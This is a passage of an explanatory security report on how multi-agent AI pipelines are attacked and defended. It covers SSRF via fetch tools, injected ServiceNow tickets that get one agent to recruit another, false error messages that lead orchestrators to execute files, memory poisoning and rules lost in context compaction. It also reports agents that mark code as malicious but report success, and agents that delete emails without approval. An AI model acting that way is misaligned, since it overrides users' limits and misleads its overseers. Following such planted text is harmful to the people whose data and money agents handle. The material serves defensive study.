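All three parts of excessive agency were present. The agent could run arbitrary commands, the token covered far more than domains, and nobody had to approve the deletion. Railway had safer tools for agents, including an assistant that stages destructive changes for a person to review. The agent never used them, because it had a token and could reach the API directly.

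### Making an agent fetch an internal address

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to an address that the attacker can't reach. The request comes from inside the network, so it passes the firewall, and an internal service may answer it without requiring a login.

Suppose the refund pipeline's intake agent can open links, because customers often link to photographs of broken items. An attack might go like this:

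1. The attacker files a ticket with a link that points to an internal address and describes it as a photograph of the damage.
2. The agent calls its fetch tool with that address, as it would for any photograph.
3. The tool, which runs on the company's server, sends the request, and the internal service replies.
4. The harness puts the reply into the agent's context. From there it may reach the case file, a message to the customer or another link that the agent opens.

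The attacker needs step 4 to read the reply. But some internal addresses trigger an action when requested, so an attack on those is complete at step 3.

The instance metadata service is a valuable target on a rented cloud server. Programs on the server can query it at a fixed address, often 169.254.169.254, for information about their machine, which can include temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. The IETF draft lists it as a target, along with internal services and services that accept connections only from the same machine. In ordinary SSRF, the attacker has to find an input field that takes a web address, but an attacker targeting an agent only needs text that causes the model to write the address into a tool call.

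Researchers have found this weakness in widely used products. In January 2026, researchers reported that Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server would fetch any address without checking whether it was internal, according to Bishop Fox, a security testing company. The server converts documents to simple text, so an operator may not think of it as a network tool. On an Amazon cloud server, an attacker could use it to obtain the credentials of the machine's assigned role. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* adds that this applies to machines using the first version of Amazon's metadata service. The second version requires the caller to obtain a session token with a different type of request, which a simple fetch tool usually can't send.

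Other cases affected platforms for building agents. SecurityWeek reports that Jacob Krut, a security engineer, used the ChatGPT feature that connects custom assistants to outside services to query a metadata service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes an older case of reaching Microsoft's metadata service and internal databases through Copilot Studio. *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), concerns LibreChat, an open alternative to ChatGPT. By default, one version let its agents contact any service, including LibreChat's own internal components.

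Researchers found these flaws, and none of the cases is a known theft. Krut entered the address himself while configuring a ChatGPT assistant, so that case doesn't show that planted text would have worked. Across the cases, developers repeatedly gave agents a fetch tool inside the network without limiting where it could go.

### Permitted calls that do harm together

Some attacks use only calls that the agent is supposed to make. OWASP describes a personal assistant that summarizes a user's email through a plugin that can also send messages. A hostile email contains instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Reading the inbox is the assistant's job and sending email is a normal function of the plugin, but together these calls leak the user's correspondence.

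OWASP uses this example to show that removing any one of the three excesses would block the attack. The developer could choose a plugin that only reads mail, log the assistant in with read-only permission, or require the user to press "send" on each message. The first two wouldn't interfere with the mail assistant's job, because it never needed to send anything. A support pipeline usually needs to write to customers, so its developer can't solve the problem by removing the tool that sends messages.

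Two agents in the refund pipeline could leak customer data together even if each looks fairly safe in a separate review. The research agent can read every customer's record but can't contact anyone. Suppose the company adds a worker that emails the customer about the outcome but can't access the customer database. The research agent can write another customer's address into the case file, and the email worker can copy it into a reply. OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as alone, and warns that pairing sensitive reads with external sends can disclose data.

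Requiring a person to approve outgoing emails blocks only one way an agent can leak data. OpenAI makes this point about an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. By the time someone reviews a reply, the agent has already read the customer records, and it may be able to send them out by another permitted route. For example, an agent that can open links can put a customer's address in a link to an attacker's server, which receives the address as soon as the tool makes the request.

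An agent can also combine calls simply by repeating one. If the payments API rejects any refund above $100, a thief who can cause 500 refunds of $80 still gets $40,000. According to OWASP, limiting the rate of calls can reduce such damage and allow more time to notice it, but doesn't prevent excessive agency. The six agencies warn that agents may also chain tools in sequences that nobody foresaw, which can turn a small error into a large one even without an attacker. A company can test the dangerous pairs of tools it has thought of, but 20 tools make 190 possible pairs, and longer sequences add more.

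### Capability gating and per-call authorization

Capability gating limits an agent to the tools its work requires. It would have denied the research agent access to `update_customer`, but it can't prevent the altered refund, because the payments worker needs `issue_refund` for legitimate refunds.

Distinguishing a legitimate refund from the altered one requires per-call authorization, which checks whether the argument values are allowed for this principal and task. A refund rule might require the destination to match the account on record for the order. To apply that rule, the software needs the order number and an account record that the agents can't change. It can do this without interpreting the ticket or determining whether an attacker wrote it.

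In a June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic examined whether common agent frameworks make such a check by default. He looked at LangChain with its companion library LangGraph; LlamaIndex, another library for building agents; and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The check had to run after the model emits a tool call and before the tool acts, apply fixed rules to the actual argument values, and block the call if it fails the check or the check itself breaks down.

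He answered it by reading public source code at pinned commits, which are exact saved versions that other people can inspect.

| Framework | Versions | What happens to a call by default | What a developer can add or set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | 00ad96c and bdb323e | The framework finds the tool by name, usually checks the format of the arguments and runs it | An approval step for a person |
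| LlamaIndex | v0.14.23 (520aa4e) | The framework checks that a tool with that name exists and runs it with the model's arguments | A pause for a person, written into an individual tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | The toolkit forwards the model's values, such as amount, customer and payment reference | A list of allowed actions and a restricted API key |

All three frameworks let the developer limit the available tools or actions, but none checks by default whether the argument values are authorized. LangChain's callbacks, which are functions that run when a tool call occurs, are not a dependable way to add this check, because Mellafe Zuvic found that their return values do not reliably block the call. In LlamaIndex, a call to a nonexistent tool produces an error message for the model but no security event, so an agent trying out tool names may not set off an alarm.

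He also demonstrated the result with two LangChain tools, `update_payout_account` and `issue_refund`, connected to a mock merchant system. In place of a fooled model, he used a fixed output containing a request to change the payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain ran the tool, and the mock system recorded the new account. A companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result, while ScopeGate, a control he proposes in the same paper, denied the call. Using a fixed output makes the test repeatable, but the test then shows only what happens after a model has been fooled.

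The audit covers default behavior in public code. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and did not inspect Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make further checks. He claims no specific vulnerability in any product and describes the gap as a documented design choice. He also has a control to promote, but this matters less than it would if he were reporting an attack rate, because anyone can read the code. Later versions may behave differently, and the audit doesn't show how many companies using these frameworks have left out the check.

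The frameworks are designed to leave this check to the integrator, the developer who connects the framework to a company's systems. This is reasonable because only the company's database records which order `acct_CUSTOMER_17` belongs to, so a general library can't verify it. OWASP also recommends putting authorization in the systems that carry out the action. If the payments API already compares the refund's destination with the order, it will reject the altered refund whichever framework sent it.

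An agent runs normally without the check, so a developer can connect `issue_refund`, see legitimate refunds go through, and assume that the list of allowed tools is a complete permission system. The integrator has to define the check, but a framework could refuse to run tools that move money until it exists. Frameworks don't do this, and one reason may be that it would inconvenience people building demonstrations.

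### A permitted payment outside the task

Checking argument values would not stop every wrong payment. A rule that checks vendors and amounts could allow the subscription renewal that OpenAI's invoice agent attempted. But the renewal is also a contract with legal consequences, and the company had authorized payments of a certain kind but not a new contract.

An honest refund case can go wrong in the same way. A customer reports a broken lamp and asks for a replacement. The research agent finds that the lamp is out of stock, and the review agent approves a refund to close the case. The payments worker sends $80 to `acct_CUSTOMER_17`. The amount and account are correct, but the customer asked for a replacement and might have been willing to wait for one.

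A rule could catch this case if the request type were a fixed field and the payments API accepted refunds only for refund requests. But someone would have to set that field reliably, and in the pipeline as drawn, the intake agent would infer it from the ticket. OpenAI's answer is to give the agent authority only for the assigned task and require independent approval for any new commitment. This works well when a company can define in advance what counts as a new commitment. A contract renewal is fairly easy to recognize, but support staff make many smaller decisions that nobody has written down as rules, and companies often use agents to handle those.

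## How does a compromise spread from one agent to another?

In the altered refund, only the intake agent read the attacker's text. The other three read messages from other agents, none of which indicated that the new account number came from an outsider.

Summaries easily lose this kind of information. A careful summary of the ticket would say that the writer claims to have a new account and offers no proof. A more typical one might read "payment details updated to `acct_ATTACKER`", because the operator asked for something short. The claim now looks like a fact, and the harness delivers it to the research agent under the intake agent's name. Defenses aimed at tickets no longer help. A developer's instruction to the research agent to distrust customer text doesn't cover a message from the intake agent, and a filter on the support form has already let the ticket through.

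*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives an example in which a tool response tells a pipeline's compliance agent to approve all requests. The agent sends an approval to the orchestrator, which trusts it and passes it on without checking the request again.

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) measured how much an outside influence on one agent affects the agents after it. They built chains of three agents that judged whether voters should remove 32 Taiwanese officials in the 2025 recall campaigns. Every agent had the same background evidence, and each passed its verdict and a written reason to the next. They then showed the first agent ten real social media comments, most of them in favor of recall. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent's verdict by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's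 by 0.078. More than half of the effect was gone by the third agent, but its verdict still shifted toward comments it had never seen.

Reading the agents' messages would not have revealed the cause. Only 4.9% of the first agent's reasons repeated a claim from the comments, although the reasons became more negative in tone. They also carried most of the influence. When agents passed on only a verdict and a confidence level, the average drift in later agents fell from 0.097 to 0.021. This suggests handing over fixed fields instead of prose where possible. The refund attack would survive that change, though, because an account number is itself a field. (The experiment also measured opinions on a political question, and a wrong tool call may spread differently.)

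### Four routes between agents

| Route | In the refund pipeline | The receiving agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed instructions | The intake summary tells the research agent to use the new account | Treating a stranger's request as a colleague's |
| Forged approvals | A line in the case file claims that the review agent has approved the refund | Treating a sentence about a decision as the decision |
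| Impersonated or falsely advertised agents | An outside program poses as the parcel carrier's agent | Trusting a name or a self-description |
| Shared state | A false account number sits in the case file that later agents read | Assuming that someone has checked the record |

An attacker can openly ask one agent to relay a malicious message to another. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates this on a sample application built with Amazon Bedrock, a service for running agents. The application has an orchestrator and three workers that advise on energy use. Acting as ordinary users of the chatbot, the researchers told the orchestrator to forward a message to the solar panel worker without rewording it. The worker obeyed the message and filed a fraudulent ticket for a refund and free credits. The researchers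 had left Amazon's filter for prompt attacks off. Turning it on stopped every attack they had shown, but this result covers only attacks they had already written.

A false approval can be a forgery, such as a sentence in the case file that imitates the review agent's wording, or a real approval that the review agent gave on false evidence. If each agent cryptographically signs its messages with its own key, software can reject an approval that the review agent never sent. Signatures don't catch an approval based on false evidence, because the review agent did sign it.

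Paul and Nandy tested signing, together with a record of each message's origins, on a six-agent system for analyzing financial documents. They prepared 50 payloads for each of 14 types of attack, ran them on three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate for each type. Attacks between agents succeeded 31% of the time without the defense and 2.8% with it. Paul and Nandy say the rate fell because injected instructions can't forge a signature. However, in one of these attacks a compromised agent writes the hostile message itself, so its signature should be valid. The record of origins may explain the improvement there, but the paper only reports results for the two measures together.

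The full set of defenses also included filters at each agent's boundary, narrower tool access, and monitoring for unusual messages. Together, they cut the success rate across all attack types from 31.2% to 4.2%. (The paper's rates for the separate categories average about 3.2%, so the total is approximate.) The tests used fixed payloads, and Paul and Nandy warn that adaptive attackers may do better.

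Shared state can hide which agent sent a piece of information. Li and colleagues point out that background agents often work with partial context and exchange material through shared workspaces, so one agent can trigger another's action without a clear chain of authorization. Investigators may also struggle to reconstruct a decision, because several agents, files and retries may have contributed to it.

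### How Now Assist agents recruited one another

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle IT tickets and other internal requests, and Now Assist is its AI product. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that a user with very few permissions could plant text in a ticket that made one Now Assist agent recruit a more powerful one.

He used two agents that ServiceNow supplied. One categorized incident tickets and could only read and summarize them. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update records. The attack went like this:

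1. Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. In the description of a new ticket, INC0000002, he wrote that any agent reading it must first copy the description of INC0000001 into this ticket. If the agent couldn't do this, it could look for other agents that could.
2. An administrator asked the categorizing agent to process the new ticket.
3. The categorizing agent couldn't change records, so the platform found the Record Management agent and gave it the job.
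4. The Record Management agent copied the private text into INC0000002, where the low-privileged user could read it.

The categorizing agent got the tool it needed from another agent and acted with the administrator's rights. Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever started the interaction, unless the company configures them otherwise, so the access rules that kept the attacker out of INC0000001 did not stop the agents. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and he could email the contents of records outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

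Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The default language model supported agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find one another. The platform put all agents that a company deployed to the same channel into one team, and it marked every published agent as discoverable.

ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, ServiceNow also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. Costello agreed that the behavior was expected, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it resulted from the default options and was not a bug in the AI. He proposes that companies should have to switch the feature on themselves. This seems better than leaving it on by default, because AppOmni reports that users often don't realize the platform has grouped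 their agents, so many will never choose to restrict them. ServiceNow can still reasonably argue that collaboration between agents is what the product offers and that administrators can restrict it.

AppOmni also recommends requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send email, and dividing agents into separate teams by task. Separate teams would keep an agent that reads tickets from recruiting one that edits records, and would add no work for staff, although an attacker could still misuse any tools available to the compromised agent's team.

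The evidence is a constructed demonstration with no reported success rate, and that November AppOmni (2025) announced a product to defend against such attacks. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agent products, describes the finding as risk research, not an incident report. Still, the steps in the attack are simple, and ServiceNow does not dispute them.

### Fooling an orchestrator with a false error

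Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked the messages that an orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. Agents send an orchestrator data, such as the contents of a file, and status reports, such as errors. A useful orchestrator has to respond to an error by trying something else, so the researchers disguised their instructions as an error.

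In the simplest version, a user asks the system to show a file. The file contains a false message saying that access is denied and that the system must run the file as a program to open it. The file-reading agent reports this to the orchestrator as the result of its work. The orchestrator then tells a code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although only the OpenAI models worked with Crew AI. They ran each variant ten times. The table gives success rates averaged over the models.

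| Framework and orchestrator | Malicious local file | Web page leading to a malicious file | Older injection templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 67% | 58% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 70% | 64% | Not reported |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 77% | 58% | 1% |
| Crew AI, default | 58% | 53% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 3% | 45% | 0% |

For the web attack, the rate for a single combination of model and orchestrator ranged from 2% to 100%. (The published averages for AutoGen and MetaGPT are lower than simple means of the models' rates, so they are best read as approximate.)

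Some agents noticed the danger but didn't prevent it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it anyway. One agent's refusal protects the system only if the orchestrator learns about it and stops.

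The comparison with older injections may exaggerate how much the attack depends on having several agents. The false error is a task-aligned injection, and such framing also sharply raised attempt rates in some of Mellafe Zuvic's tests of individual models. The attack worked on groups of agents, but Triedman and colleagues describe no baseline that gave the same false error to a single agent with all the tools, so their results don't show how much of its success came from the group.

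The models are also long out of date. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested trust between agents more directly. One agent openly asked another, which had access to a terminal, to run a malicious program. Every model tested did so, though this result counts models rather than attempts. Paul and Nandy report a lower rate of 31% for attacks between agents, but they used different attacks and scoring. Neither paper repeats the false-error attack on current models.

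### What A2A does and does not authenticate

An agent that uses the A2A protocol describes itself in an Agent Card, which lists its abilities and the address where other agents can reach it. A company can require partners to sign their cards cryptographically. According to Unit 42, a signed card lets the other agent confirm its partner's identity, origin and declared capabilities. Signing prevents impersonation, but an attacker can still compromise a trusted agent, and the signed description or the agent's later messages can still be false. The protection also depends on how companies use the protocol, and Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* warns about badly implemented authentication and inadequate checks of credentials.

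An orchestrator that chooses agents by reading their cards can be misled by false claims in a card. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes how an attacker can abuse a card to "win" all the tasks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* covers a related attack, in which the card contains instructions. If the orchestrating system puts the card directly into its model's context, the model may follow those instructions and send user data to the attacker. The refund pipeline avoids both attacks because its orchestrator always starts the same four agents.

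A2A conversations can run over many turns, and a malicious agent can exploit the turns between the request and the final answer. Unit 42 described this attack in October 2025 and calls it agent session smuggling. Its researchers built a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In one demonstration, the research assistant asked harmless-looking questions until the financial assistant disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant added requirements to the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. In a normal chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

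Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack in use. The demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed. The risk is lower among agents under one administrator, so the refund pipeline would be at risk mainly if the research agent started talking to an outside agent, such as the parcel carrier's.

Unit 42 mainly recommends getting a person's approval through a channel that the model can't influence, such as a push notification. It also suggests ending a session when the other agent's instructions drift from the original task. This should catch instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, but it could miss a question to a financial assistant about the customer's investments, because that question seems relevant.

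An attacker may not need a malicious agent if authentication fails. In a second ServiceNow finding, which AppOmni calls BodySnatcher, Costello examined the connections that ServiceNow had added to let outside agents reach its own. Every customer's installation used the same secret token. If someone with the token supplied a user's email address, the platform would treat them as that user without asking for a password or a second factor. Costello posed as an administrator and had the Record Management agent create an account with full administrator rights.

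ServiceNow fixed this flaw on October 30, 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, and removed the Record Management agent. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed in January. A missing identity check is an ordinary bug that a company can patch, but the ticket attack is harder to fix because every identity in it was genuine.

### Do more reviewing agents make a pipeline safer?

A company worried that its review agent could be fooled might add four more. If each of the five misses 30% of attacks, independently of the others, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

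Reviewers are independent if an attack that fools one is no more likely than any other attack to fool the next. Five copies of one model reading the same intake summary aren't independent. If a change to the customer's account appears in the summary as fact, all five have the same reason to approve. In the extreme case, 30% of attacks fool every copy and the other 70% fool none, so the five together miss 30% of attacks, the same as one reviewer alone.

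Most real arrangements will fall between reviewers who always give the same answer and reviewers who judge independently. As a simple model, suppose the reviewers all give the same answer in a share c of cases and judge independently in the rest. The miss rate is then 0.3c + 0.3^5(1 − c).

| Share of cases with a common answer (c) | Attacks that pass all five reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
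| 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 30% |

Even a 10% overlap lets through 13 times as many attacks as full independence.

The calculation also assumes that a single objection stops the refund. If the pipeline follows the majority, an attack needs to fool only three of the five reviewers, and the miss rate is about 16% even if they are independent. But letting any reviewer block a refund flags more honest customers. If each reviewer wrongly flags 1% of honest tickets, five independent reviewers together flag 4.9%. For 10,000 honest tickets a day, that is about 490 false alarms, compared with 100 for a single reviewer.

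Running agents on different models may help a little. In the recall experiment, an agent repeated the sender's verdict 76% of the time when both used the same model and 53% of the time when they used different ones. However, Hsu and colleagues found that the mix of models in a chain made no measurable difference to how much of the comments' effect survived.

Access to evidence probably matters more. Hsu's agents could all read the background material, and when an incoming verdict conflicted with an agent's own reading of that material, the agent changed the verdict 42% of the time. By contrast, *ValueFlow* (2026) tested a writing pipeline in which a planner, a drafter and a reviser all used the same small model. The researchers instructed only the planner to hold a particular value strongly, but the value passed through the other two almost without loss. The two studies also used different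 tasks and models, so the contrast doesn't prove that access to evidence was the reason.

Reviewers may lack the evidence they need even when nobody is attacking. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write prompts for other agents, found that models omitted needed background from prompts for reviewer-style roles in 17.3% to 44.9% of cases, depending on how the agents were arranged. A reviewer with such a prompt may be unable to tell whether a consistent case file is true.

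Another check therefore helps most when it uses a different source. Software that compares the destination with the account on record doesn't rely on the reviewing agents' model or summary, although it still needs a correct order number.

### Errors that spread without an attacker

An honest mistake can spread through the pipeline the same way an attack does. In a cascading failure, one agent makes an error and the next agent relies on it. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe an agent that extracts the wrong user ID from a conversation. The next agent assumes the ID is valid and fetches another person's account. The example comes from a list of threats that they produced with generative AI and had an expert check, so it illustrates how such a failure works but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

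Suppose an honest customer asks for a refund on order 10482, and the intake agent records 10428, which belongs to someone else. The research agent looks up 10428 and finds an $80 payment and an account on record. The review agent sees a real order and a matching amount, so it approves the refund. The payments worker then sends $80 to the wrong customer. A program that compared the destination with the account on record would allow this payment, because the two match for order 10428. To catch the error, the program would also have to check that the person who filed the ticket had placed the order.

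The later agents make this mistake harder to see by adding a real payment, account and approval to the wrong order number. The finished case then looks better supported than the summary did. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) warn in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that a model's fabrications can likewise cause financial errors or corrupt a database once agents act on them.

Small error rates also accumulate across agents. If each of the four agents handles 98% of cases correctly and no agent corrects another's mistake, the pipeline handles about 92% correctly. It fails in roughly 780 of 10,000 cases, compared with 200 for a single agent with the same error rate. A real pipeline may do better, since later agents will correct some errors and others will be harmless.

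Failures can also spread through the infrastructure around the agents. Li and colleagues describe how one failed component can leave later agents stalled, producing wrong output or retrying repeatedly, and how each retry adds load to systems that other agents share. Recovery software may also repeat an action that already succeeded. If the payments API sends the $80 but its confirmation never arrives, the orchestrator may record a failure and start the payments worker again. The customer then receives $160, unless the API recognizes the second request as a repeat.

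## What changes when a session runs for hours or days?

The double refund happens because the orchestrator's record no longer matches what the payments API has done. Such mismatches have little time to develop in a session that lasts a few seconds. A session that runs for hours keeps much more state, and any of it can carry an attacker's text or an outdated fact into later steps.

| State | Purpose | How it carries hostile content | How it goes stale |
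|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model reads at each step | A ticket from step 3 can still affect step 200 | An order record fetched in the morning stays there unchanged |
| Summary of earlier context | Replaces old text when the context is full | A customer's claim turns into a fact | An instruction drops out |
| Checkpoint | Lets a crashed session resume | Resuming brings back a ticket that staff have since deleted | Work continues from hours-old records |
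| Long-term memory | Notes for later sessions | A false account number reaches other customers' cases | An agent applies last year's refund policy |
| Queued jobs | Work waiting for a free worker | A refund approved on false evidence is still waiting after staff discover the attack | The facts behind the approval change |

Staff who delete a malicious ticket may therefore leave its contents in several other places.

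### How a false note becomes a wrong payment

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in state that an agent will read in later steps or sessions. In the refund pipeline, the obvious target is the research agent's notes on earlier cases. An attack could have four stages:

1. **Write.** On Monday, an attacker files a ticket about a parcel that arrived broken. One passage says that refunds for this carrier's damaged parcels go through a clearing account, `acct_ATTACKER`. The research agent records this as a useful fact about the carrier.
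2. **Storage.** The harness saves the note under the research agent's name, without the ticket. The attacker's own case may end in a refusal, which makes no difference to the note.
3. **Retrieval.** On Friday, an honest customer reports a broken parcel from the same carrier. The harness searches the notes for similar cases and adds Monday's note to the context.
4. **Effect.** The research agent puts `acct_ATTACKER` in its finding, and the payments worker sends the honest customer's $80 there.

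The attack can fail because the agent doesn't write the note, the search doesn't return it, or the agent reads it but still uses the account on record. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore measures writing, retrieval and use separately. It also points out that the software that writes memories may shorten or rephrase the planted text. Searching the stored notes for the attacker's wording may thus find nothing.

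### Measured attacks on memory

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single planted text through five open-source memory systems. They ran sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each task in a separate session with a fresh context. They added the attacker's text once, to one tool result in the first session, so the attacker needed to control only that result. After each session, the memory system saved what it classed as useful, and before the next one it retrieved what it classed as relevant.

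The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna. A second model wrote the optimized wording, revising it based on how earlier versions did in practice runs. This attacker also needed a description of the memory system and an imitation of it for those runs.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried out the attack | The same, with optimized wording | The same, with a long harmless history already in memory |
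|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The attacker's text was easy to store in four of the five systems, and most of the variation came after storage. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text exactly, but its search returned short facts about how things are related, which didn't include the text.

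The last column is probably the closest to a pipeline that has been running for months. Before those trials, the researchers filled each memory with about 50 earlier conversations, which competed with the planted text for retrieval. These trials also mixed all four kinds of task, so the history doesn't explain the whole drop, but every system's rate was lower than in mixed trials without the history. A low rate per task can still affect many runs. With Memora, the attack succeeded in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs.

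Monitoring only the session in which the agent reads the text can miss an attack that happens later. In tests of the optimized wording on Graphiti, the agent carried out the attack in that first session in 4.3% of runs and in a later session in 30.1%.

An agent that acted on the hostile text could also save a record of what it had done, and this record repeated the instruction. Deleting the original note would have left these copies in place. With A-MEM and the optimized wording, about 63% of the later tasks that retrieved hostile text retrieved at least one such copy or rewritten entry.

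In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that remember facts about their users. The attacker controlled only a document that the user gave to the assistant, and used a reusable template to make the assistant save a false memory. When the model chose what to save, the template worked in 91.5% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for memories meant to change an agent's later actions.

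The false memory mainly affected later requests on related topics. In the trials about actions, a separate model selected which memories to retrieve, and it included the false one for 94% to 98% of related requests and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When the false memory was in an agent's context for a related request, the agent acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. Across all stages, the attack succeeded for 3% to 66% of related requests, depending on the model. A refund pipeline is more exposed to this attack because nearly all its cases are related to one another.

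Some earlier figures were higher. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an attack whose developers claimed to have planted their text in over 95% of trials and to have succeeded in over 70% of trials on most datasets. The paper argues that they tested it mostly in idealized settings, and the drop that Yang and colleagues found with a fuller memory supports this objection.

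Telling the model to be careful works better against some attacks than others. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an optimized instruction not to form memories from outside content cut the rate of false memories on Kimi-K2.6 from 95% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the instruction raised it to 64.6%. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list measures that depend less on the model, including labels that record where a memory came from and checks on how old it is. If each note in the refund pipeline carried the number of its source ticket, and later notes based on it inherited that number, staff could delete everything that came from a malicious ticket. A simpler rule that the research agent's notes may never supply an account number would stop this particular attack, and the pipeline doesn't need the notes for that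 because the customer database has the current number.

### Instructions that disappear from summaries

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness usually has a model summarize the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *RECAP* (2026) uses a typical prompt for a handoff summary that covers progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and any critical data. The harness then keeps only the original task, the summary and the most recent action with its result.

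The agent can't tell from the summary what is missing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) makes the broader point that errors can't be detected from the shortened context alone.

Instructions about how to work are at particular risk of being lost in compaction, because the task can proceed without them. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the restriction. When the user repeated the restriction after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13, so the lost text accounted for much of the problem but not all of it.

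That agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model by late 2026. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth. For the models with the largest context windows, compacting earlier and more often barely changed the task scores, so a company that measures only how many tasks its agents complete would not notice the missing rules. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

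In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested rules closer to those of a payments team. Seven models each received a rule, worked until the harness summarized the session, and then got a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in context, but after one summary, the models did so in 30% of trials. For a rule that limited purchases to $100, the rate rose from 0% to 43%, though with only 21 trials. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%, so a company that allows longer summaries should lose fewer rules.

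Whether an agent still follows a rule after compaction depends heavily on where the operator puts it. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness kept through compaction, but an increase of 50 percentage points when it was in a user's message and 33 when it was in a tool result. In the refund pipeline, the standing refund policy would probably survive, but an instruction that staff send during the day, such as holding all refunds for one carrier until the carrier finishes an investigation, might not.

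An attacker can also try to get a rule removed. Chen planted text in tool results telling the summarizer to leave the rule out. With fixed wording, models broke the rule in 28% of trials on average, about the same as with no attack. But optimized wording worked on every model, and one that had never broken the rule under the fixed wording now broke it in 65% of trials.

Chen's harness restored the rule after each summary, using only about 47 tokens, and violations returned to 0%. Wang and colleagues stored such restrictions separately and appended them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. Both methods depend on identifying the rule first. The model will probably follow a rule it can read, but this isn't guaranteed, so the payments API should also enforce any spending limit.

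### Stored instructions and the Lilli case

Restoring the rules from a saved copy helps only if nobody has changed the copy. In March 2026, a security startup reported that an intruder could have rewritten the instructions of a large company's AI system, because they were in a database that its software could write to.

Lilli is an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall says its automated attack agent found 22 API endpoints that required no login. One of them saved users' searches and had a SQL injection flaw, which let a caller run text as a database command. Lilli's code handled the values in each request safely but inserted the field names directly into the command. CodeWall claims that its agent had read and write access to the whole production database within two hours.

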